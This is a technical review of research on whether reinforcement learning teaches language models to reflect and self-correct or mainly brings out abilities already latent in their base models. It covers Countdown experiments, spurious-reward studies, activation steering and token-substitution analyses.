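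A pilot study by Liu and colleagues suggests that longer answers during training don't necessarily show that a model is learning to reflect, as many readers assumed of R1-Zero. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if the checker couldn't read it, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was right. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned to finish in time and use the right format, and its answers got shorter. Then it began to make more attempts within each answer, and its answers got longer again. The team attributes this pattern to the reward rules, since the base model was already retrying before training began. In a separate run on mathematics, the number of reflective phrases didn't consistently rise and fall with answer length.

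In their March paper, Liu and colleagues identified another cause in GRPO itself. The usual formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer gets half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer. This favors long wrong answers over short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show the division by length, so it's unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero.

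R1-Zero's longer answers also make DeepSeek's word counts harder to interpret. On the MATH problems, Liu and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 621 characters from DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong answers averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both lengths grew about eightfold, but DeepSeek's count of ten reflective words grew only five- to sevenfold. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different texts, but it suggests that R1-Zero may not have used these words more often per page than its base model did. "Wait" is an exception, since the model almost never used it at first and later used it frequently.

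### Superficial self-reflection

Reading answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pre-training on mathematics, Liu and colleagues found four outcomes of reflection:

- the model checks a correct answer and confirms it;
- it corrects a mistake;
- it changes a correct answer to a wrong one;
- it repeats its checks without ever reaching a valid answer.

They call the last two superficial self-reflection. In one case the model had correctly found x = 12, then added x = 4 when it rechecked its answer. They also counted reflective phrases in the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and at every temperature most were in wrong answers.

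That count is weaker evidence about whether reflection helps than it seems. With the same template, this model solved only 33% of a similar set of MATH problems, so about two thirds of the phrases would be in wrong answers even if reflection made no difference. The count also includes every repetition of a phrase in an answer stuck in a loop.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection, because only reflection that leads to a correct answer raises the reward. If they are right, reflection should be more useful in R1-Zero than in its base model.

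### Whether reflection helps after training

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's answers are more accurate when they contain reflection. They chose MATH questions on which at least one of eight answers contained reflection, then sampled 100 answers to each question. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

Comparing answers to the same question is a good design because it prevents hard questions from distorting the result by prompting more reflection. But R1-Zero scored 95.9% on MATH-500 by DeepSeek's measurement, which left little room for improvement. If a model answers a question correctly nearly every time, with or without reflection, the difference is close to zero and the question counts as one where reflection didn't help. The result rules out a large benefit on most of these questions, but reflection may still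 have helped on the few that were difficult for R1-Zero.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what happens between a model's first answer and its last. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to mark each point where a rollout reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94% of them. The study counted the text between two successive answers as a reflection.

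Over 90% of reflections ended with the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because many reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. The method also misses corrections made before the first answer, such as the one in the 17 × 24 example, because it counts everything up to that point as the first try.

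They also tested how reflection in training data affects performance. They fine-tuned two post-trained models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on several versions of a set of correct solutions. Each version cut the solutions off after a different answer, from the first to the sixth. Every version had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. These models learned by imitating finished solutions, and reinforcement learning may work differently.

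Reflection can also make answers worse after training. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and reported what it called "Oops Moments", in which the model reaches a correct result, starts an unnecessary check and changes the result to a wrong one. In one example, the model writes "Wait, let me double check...", adds a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs that isn't part of the problem, and gives the wrong answer 15. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a base model, so reinforcement learning hadn't removed it.

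The Alibaba team calls the phenomenon prevalent, but its examples can't establish whether it outweighs useful corrections. In all eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, the final answers were slightly more accurate than the first ones, so reflection after a first answer corrected more answers than it spoiled.

### Why reflection and failure occur together

The most pessimistic evidence comes from d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO and saved checkpoints every 50 steps. They gave the smallest model cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a grid to free a car. The larger models got only the math problems. They sampled eight answers per problem from each checkpoint at each of four temperatures,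 for a total of more than a million answers.

GPT-4o then judged whether each answer contained a shift, meaning that the model switched strategies partway through. This test is stricter than looking for the word "wait". On MATH-500, GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with a majority of human raters. The table gives the percentages, including those for two finished models that the researchers tested for comparison.

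| Model | Task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.22 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.65 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.50 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.04 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.51 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
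| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 4.96 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of answers overall and didn't become more frequent with training. For the smallest model, accuracy across all three tasks was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. The paper concludes that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a means of self-correction.

However, combining the tasks is misleading. About 83% of the smallest model's shifts were in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift, so shifts look very harmful mainly because they were common in a task the model couldn't do. The same thing can happen within a task. If a model changes its approach more often on hard problems, answers with shifts will be less accurate even if the shifts are harmless or useful.

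D'Aliberti and Ribeiro therefore also compared answers to the same problem. On mathematics, the smallest model's raw accuracy was 18.4 points lower in answers with a shift, but only about 8.3 points lower after they controlled for the problem and the temperature, so these two factors accounted for more than half of the apparent harm. On crosswords, the model did better with a shift, but after the same adjustment the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

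Even the remaining 8 points don't show that shifts do harm, because the model may shift more often in attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 60 it makes no early mistake, and 54 of these end in the right answer. In the other 40 it makes an early mistake. It writes "wait" in ten of these and recovers in three, and the other 30 all fail. Attempts with "wait" are then 30% accurate and attempts without it are 60% accurate, even though the only effect of "wait" was to rescue three attempts that would have failed.

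Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more after their first answer on easier sets of problems, perhaps because they reached an answer sooner and had more room left to check it. Whether hard problems prompt more reflection seems to depend on whether you count changes of approach before the first answer or checks after it.

The study is also limited as evidence about a model like R1-Zero. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, and shifts stayed rare, so the study can't show what happens once training has made reflection common. Its results for DeepSeek-R1 don't reliably fill this gap, because the model scored only about 54% on answers without a shift, whereas DeepSeek reports 97.3% on the same problems. Something in the set-up, perhaps the length limit or the strict matching of answers, must have lowered the score. The paper also gives two different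 rates of shifts for this model, 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

Having a model reconsider every answer can avoid the problem of which attempts attract reflection. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the smallest model a second time on every mathematics problem, with an added instruction to reconsider, whether or not the first answer was right. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. These are about 23% of the initially wrong answers and about 23% of the initially right ones, so the instruction did not particularly protect right answers. Accuracy rose because about twice as many answers were wrong as right in the first run. Since the instruction came from outside, this tests what the model can do when told to reconsider, as do the "Wait," experiments on partly trained models.

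*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) took the more direct approach of measuring a model's chance of success before and after it reflected. The model was asked to reflect over successive rounds on problems from the 2025 AIME. In some attempts its chance of success rose sharply, while in others it stayed the same or fell. The paper also tested two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Reflection raised the chance of success more often in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1.5 billion.

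## Two small models trained on the Countdown number game

If reinforcement learning amplifies reflection that a base model already produces, a model that reflects more at the start should gain more from the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) compared the gains of two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They then changed Llama's reasoning habits and trained it again, to test whether those habits caused the difference in gains.

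They used Countdown, the number game from Liu and colleagues' pilot study, in which the player may add, subtract, multiply and divide to reach a target. In one puzzle the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. If the player may leave numbers out, as the rules in *LLM-First Search* (2025) allow, 25 + 3 + 4 is enough. If the player must use all four, starting with 30 + 4 = 34 and 34 − 3 = 31 gets close, but only 25 is left, and no operation on 31 and 25 gives 32. The player has to drop that start and try another. Since 8 × 4 = 32 and the other three numbers can make 8, the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

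This solution involves all four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues counted. Checking whether 31 and 25 can give 32 is verification, and dropping the first attempt is backtracking. Going from 32 to 8 × 4 is working backwards from the target, and aiming for 8 is setting a subgoal. The puzzle needs little mathematical knowledge, but players can rarely tell from the first step whether it will lead to a solution, so being able to backtrack is a large advantage.

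### The same training, two outcomes

The team trained both models with PPO for 250 steps, each with 256 puzzles and four rollouts per puzzle. A right answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60%, and Llama at about 30%. Other groups got similar results. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Qwen-2.5-3B reached a reward of 0.57 after 250 steps with either PPO or GRPO, and accuracy made up nine tenths of that reward. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), GRPO raised the score of the post-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.8% to 37.8%.

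GPT-4o-mini counted the behaviours in each answer. Before training, Qwen showed more of all four than either Llama or Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times Qwen's size. Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its accuracy, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, a kind of checking that counts of written verification miss.

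Different companies trained these two models on different text, so the models differ in much more than their use of verification and backtracking. The comparison alone can't show that these behaviors caused Qwen's larger gain.

### Giving Llama the behaviours first

Gandhi and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 worked Countdown solutions, a stage they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions to use only certain behaviours. One set of solutions used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one used all four behaviours. Both Llama and Qwen improved substantially after priming with backtracking.

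The controls test other explanations for Llama's improvement:

| Priming before reinforcement learning | Llama's result afterwards | Explanation that the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen | Llama cannot learn the game well |
| The same behaviours, but only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions | Llama needed to see right answers |
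| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% | Any fine-tuning on the puzzles would have helped |
| Placeholder tokens, matched for length | About 30–35% | Llama only needed to write longer answers |

The wrong-answer control is the most surprising because it shows that Llama didn't need examples of correct solutions. The content of the examples may still have mattered, since a wrong solution can contain correct sums and an orderly search.

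There is also a gap in this design. Every set with real reasoning included backtracking, and the empty and placeholder controls contained no reasoning at all. Ordinary worked solutions without backtracking might have helped just as much. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, made that comparison with post-trained models. They used a search program to build Countdown solutions with a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last good step. After fine-tuning on these solutions and then reinforcement learning, the models solved these percentages of puzzles:

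| Wrong turns per example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |

On Countdown, examples with one wrong turn worked far better than flawless ones. A flawless solution starts with the right step but doesn't show how to find it, so it helps little with a new puzzle. More backtracking wasn't always better, though. On easier puzzles about transforming a row of coloured cells, flawless examples worked best for all three models. Backtracking seems to help when the task requires a search.

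Llama's improvement shows that the missing habits took little training to add. Because priming supplies worked examples of backtracking, the improvement isn't evidence that Llama had a latent ability to backtrack. After priming with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent, and working backwards and setting subgoals less frequent.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether the examples had to come from Countdown. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set that showed the four behaviours and a set that showed almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each. They then continued Llama's pre-training on one set or the other before training it on Countdown. Llama did about as well as the small Qwen model after pre-training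 on the set with the behaviours, but improved only a little after pre-training on the other. Both sets had the same format and amount of mathematical text, so these factors don't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that pre-training text can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ordinary web pages, because the team prompted Qwen-2.5-32B to include the behaviours when it rewrote the first set, so Llama was learning partly from text generated by a Qwen model. The team also found that backtracking and verification were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents, even in mathematical text.

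### Ten base models, and longer answers without more checking

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model may need these behaviours at the start to make good use of longer reasoning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models. They used GRPO to train ten base models, each on about 8,000 grade-school and competition problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and format earned nothing. They then used GPT-4o to look for verification, backtracking, subgoals and enumeration (trying cases one by one) in the models' answers to olympiad problems.

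All ten models became more accurate. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for the eight models whose change in behaviour the paper describes.

| Model | Before | After | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | Little of any behaviour throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | Verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold |
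| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | Mainly more subgoals |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | Mainly more subgoals |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Frequent from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Frequent from the start, little change |

Answers got longer in nine of the ten models, but the longer answers didn't always contain more checking. Mistral-7B's were mixed-language gibberish. The two larger Qwen models in the table gained about 15 points but hardly changed how often they verified or backtracked, so most of their improvement must have come from something else, such as using the checks better or making fewer mistakes.

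Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest model to reconcile with the view that the behaviours must exist before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging from scratch. But each training step used 8,192 rollouts, so GRPO can reinforce reflection that is too rare to show up in a small test, as in R1-Zero's training. The model may only need to make an occasional useful check at the start.

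Llama-3.1-8B also began to verify more without any priming, so the Llama model that stalled on Countdown doesn't show that the whole family is unable to learn this. The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama on easy problems. When they trained Mistral-7B on hard ones, it earned too few rewards and its training collapsed.

The results also depend on how researchers count reflective behaviour. In DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers, words such as "recheck" and "wait" stayed rare throughout training, but when GPT-4o labelled the answers, it found a clear rise in reflective behaviour. In some of the examples it identified, the model recalculated a result without saying that it was checking. However, GPT-4o was prompted to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which encourages generous labelling, and longer answers give it more text to label.

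Fine-tuning can also limit what a model achieves through later reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instruction data before reinforcement learning. Its best average score after reinforcement learning was 49.6% with no fine-tuning, 44.6% with 20 steps and 34.0% with 4,000. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they primed Qwen with empty reasoning, after which it stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

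### Improvement under random rewards

In these experiments, the reward told the model which answers were right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced it with rewards that carried little or no such information and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. These are the gains on MATH-500, from a starting score of 49.4%:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
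| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced 74% of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo2 models, however, mostly scored about the same or worse after training with random rewards. On the 2025 AIME, which was too recent for any of the models to have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score changed by between −0.4 and +4.5 points with the other rewards.

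Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to something the model already did. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B from 36.8% to 15.2%.

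According to the team, random rewards can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule. Suppose the rule stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.08 and probabilities can't exceed 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cancels some of the upward pushes on rare tokens and none on very common ones, so common habits tend to grow. When the team removed clipping, separate runs improved or got worse by chance.

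Other researchers dispute this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations. One is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. The other is that clipping has too small an effect to explain the result, and that stronger models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family. The review leaves the question open.

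Some of the apparent learning in *Spurious Rewards* may only make up for a poor prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include the paper in a critique of work whose reported scores differ from official or standardised ones. Zeng and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 63.6% on MATH-500 before training, 14 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Measured from 63.6%, the gain would be about 7 points with random rewards and about 15 with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that the model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even meaningless placeholder text could improve its score.

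More self-checking and higher accuracy after training don't prove that the model learned from its rewards which checks were useful. If a base model already checks itself often, training might amplify that habit, as it amplified the use of Python. But that case study was about code, and nobody has shown that random rewards improve error correction.

### What a base model has already read

"Base" refers to a stage of training, so a base model's training text may include more than ordinary human writing. Zeng and colleagues attribute the early reflection of Qwen2.5 models to the large amount of synthetic data used in pre-training. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

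Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, argues that Qwen2.5-Math may have trained on variants of test questions with different numbers. The model stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change, but it stops using code when the story around them changes. The post acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle this without the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation problems in MATH are similar.

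OLMo-2 allows a cleaner test because its developers publish its checkpoints and data. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at the end of its main pre-training, after 3.9 trillion tokens, with the same model after 5 billion more tokens from a curated, task-focused mixture. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. When the rollouts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The problems were synthetic, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gain.

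The best run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, but picking the best run requires the answer key, so the averages are a fairer measure. The later checkpoint was also already better at arithmetic. Even so, adding about 0.1% more text of a different kind changed how the model responded to the same training. In another comparison, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a low starting score is a poor predictor of what reinforcement learning can bring out.

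Much of the evidence for reflection in base models comes from Qwen, including Zhu and colleagues' experiments with activations and the reflective phrases that Liu and colleagues counted. Those findings hold for Qwen, but they may reflect its developers' choice of data more than the effects of pre-training on ordinary text. Shao and colleagues recommend checking such results on other model families. Using a family with public training data would also let researchers look for the source of the skill.

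## Changing a base model's output without retraining it

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. Researchers can instead keep a base model's parameters fixed and change its activations, or a few of the words in its output, as it generates text. If this reproduces most of the gain from reinforcement learning, the base model probably already had most of the abilities behind that gain.

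Like any nudge, the change must not supply the skill itself. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers below 1,000, so someone who knew them could raise any model's score to 100% by dictating a few digits at the end of each solution. The text would barely change, but the score would no longer measure the model's ability.

### Steering a model towards backtracking

Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it writes. Zhu and colleagues used steering to raise the accuracy of base Qwen models. They also steered fine-tuned models away from reflection, which cut the length of the answers by up to about a third with little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a stranger result from steering a Llama model.

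They compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that base model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where the distilled model backtracked in its solutions. They then ran the base model on the same solutions and recorded its activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each of these sentences. To get a vector, they averaged these activations and subtracted the average over the text in general.

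Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. A vector made from the distilled model's own activations pointed in a similar direction and gave the same results in both models.

So the base model's activations contain something that tends to precede a good moment to backtrack, and fine-tuning trained the model to act on it. The vector doesn't simply make the word "wait" more probable, and nobody knows what it represents. Ward, Lin and colleagues report in a summary on the forum LessWrong that they tested whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive. The vector was also active in much of the text where no backtracking followed, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

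The base model's failure to respond is weak evidence that it cannot backtrack. The team counted only "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that reconsidered its work using different words would have scored zero. And because the distilled model learned by imitation, the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would do with the same direction.

### "When, not how"

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, made a broader claim. In their view a base model can already carry out the individual operations of reasoning, such as verifying a result or backtracking, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to use each one. They tested this by steering base models at moments chosen by their trained versions:

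1. An algorithm sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations.
2. For each category, the team trained a vector that made the base model more likely to write what the trained model would have written.
3. The base model then solved new problems while the trained model read along. Wherever the two predicted different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the program added that category's vector to the base model's activations.

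The table gives the results on MATH-500 for four Qwen2.5 base models whose trained versions had only reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Base score | Steered | Trained | Recovery rate | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 12.2% |

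Steering 5–12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gain on average across three sets of mathematics problems. It recovered only about 11% for five other models that had learned wholly or partly by imitating worked reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that imitation teaches a model new operations, while reinforcement learning mostly organises those it already has. They concede that the lower recovery may instead be because their vectors were worse at capturing what imitation changes.

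Ward and colleagues had studied one of those five pairs. For that pair, steering Llama-3.1-8B recovered between −5.5% and 1.2% of the gain, even with this more elaborate method. The base model's failure to backtrack may therefore reflect this pair more than base models in general.

The results depended on which vector was used and when. In two of the Qwen2.5 models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain on two test sets. Picking the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and with random vectors the models did worse than with no steering.

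This is good evidence that the base models could do more than their usual output showed, but the timing of the vectors came entirely from the trained model. The team also fitted the vectors to the trained model's words, so the vectors may have supplied some of the knowledge of how to reason. Venhoff and colleagues rightly reply that a handful of vectors cannot hold the answers to the problems, but the vectors could still carry general habits, such as finishing an answer properly. Some of the recovered gain may have come from such habits, because the 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one, which is hard to explain by reasoning ability.

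### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Replacing tokens in a model's output doesn't require interpreting its activations. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. The team gave the models the same text and compared the probabilities they assigned to each next token. The probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions for one trained version and more than 98% for another. Where they differed, training had mostly shifted probability between tokens that were already among the base model's candidates. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gain from reinforcement learning, and a similar share of insertions in the other direction erased it.

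Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used this kind of substitution to compare several explanations of one model's gain from RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior fine-tuning, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

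In the main experiment, each model computed its most probable next token from the text so far. If the two tokens differed, the trained model's token went into the answer. Otherwise the base model sampled a token as usual. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 reached 18.44%.

recovery rate = (score with the change − base score) / (trained score − base score)

In 1,920 attempts, the base model was right 192 times, the combination 354 times and the trained model 371 times. The recovery rate is therefore (354 − 192) / (371 − 192), or 90.5%. The 95% interval is wide, from 77% to 109%, because there were only 120 problems. On MATH-500, the same method recovered 107% of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

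The table compares this result with other changes to the same base model on the AIME problems. The recovery rates are calculated with the formula, and a negative rate means that the change made the model worse.

| Change to the base model | Pass@1 | Recovery rate | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 0% | 30.00 |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% | 35.00 |
| Begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 17% | 35.00 |
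| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74 | 51% | 36.67 |
| Force "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48 | −59% | 20.83 |
| Force "Re", as in "Re-examining", by a fixed rule | 4.32 | −61% | 10.83 |
| Use the trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% | 43.33 |
| Reinforcement learning (for comparison) | 19.32 | 100% | 40.00 |

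### The first word

All 1,920 answers with borrowed tokens began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word and letting it generate the rest unaided recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the total gain. Most of those 5.2 points came from the trained model's choice of tokens. Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement raised pass@1 only 1.5 points above the result with "Alright" alone.

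The forced opening may account for some of the 35% simply by preventing a false start. In 43% of the answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", a leftover of the chat format.

In other models, the opening had a much larger effect. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) chose two-token openings without using an answer key. From 20 openings that a base model was likely to write, they picked the one after which its sampled answers agreed with one another most. For Olmo-3-7B, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay" raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

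Reinforcement learning made these openings more common. The probability that Olmo-3-7B used its opening rose from 0.14 before training to 0.65 after 300 steps. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most in the first two tokens and fairly little afterwards. The opening also changed how the base model answered. Phrases that announce a check appeared in 97% of Olmo's answers that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To".

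The team traced the effect to Olmo's published training data. Late pre-training included synthetic reasoning texts, 83% of which began with "Okay". The researchers repeated a short version of this stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout the data. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the edit, and "Okay" gave 38.3%. The word works, whatever its meaning, because the model was trained on careful reasoning that starts with it.

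A two-token opening contains no mathematics and does not indicate where an error is, so its effect is stronger evidence of a latent ability than the effects of steering or borrowed tokens. But the base model had learned the ability from reasoning examples that its developers put in the training text. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

Zhang and colleagues may have recovered less because they used harder problems, a smaller model and shorter answers than Wang and colleagues, who allowed up to 31,744 tokens. Problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the opening also helped Olmo-3-7B on AIME problems from 2024. No study has compared the two models under the same conditions.

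### Forcing "Wait"

The effect of an inserted word also depends on its position. Olmo's accuracy was 38% with no insertion. It rose to 69–71% when Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the model's first or second paragraph, and fell to 23–30% when they inserted it at the start of any of the next four.

Zhang and colleagues tested timing more directly with "Wait", the word most often taken as a sign of self-correction. In the trained model's answers, "Wait" often appeared after a formula, where the base model would have started a new section, so they added a rule that inserted it at such places in the base model's answers. This rule lowered pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%. Forcing both "Wait" and "Re" lowered it to 2.29%, and forcing "Wait" after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.26%.

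Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. Pass@1 was 6.25%, and none of the 282 answers with six or more insertions was correct. The trained model used "Wait" about as often and did far better. The rule may have inserted the word more often on hard problems, but that can't explain why average accuracy over all the problems fell.

These rules were crude. Once the five-token rule had fired, it tended to fire again in the same answer, and this repetition may have done as much damage as bad timing. "Wait" helped the partly trained OLMo-2 checkpoints when experimenters put it after reasoning they knew was wrong. The fixed rules applied whether or not the reasoning was wrong, so they could interrupt a correct solution. Writing "Wait" more often isn't enough, although a rule that learned from the context might do better.

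### Sampling more probable answers

Reinforcement learning might also help by making a model more consistently produce answers to which it already assigns a high probability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get this effect without training. Their method, power sampling, is designed to pick each complete answer in proportion to a power of its probability, usually the fourth. With the fourth power, an answer twice as probable as another would be picked 16 times as often.

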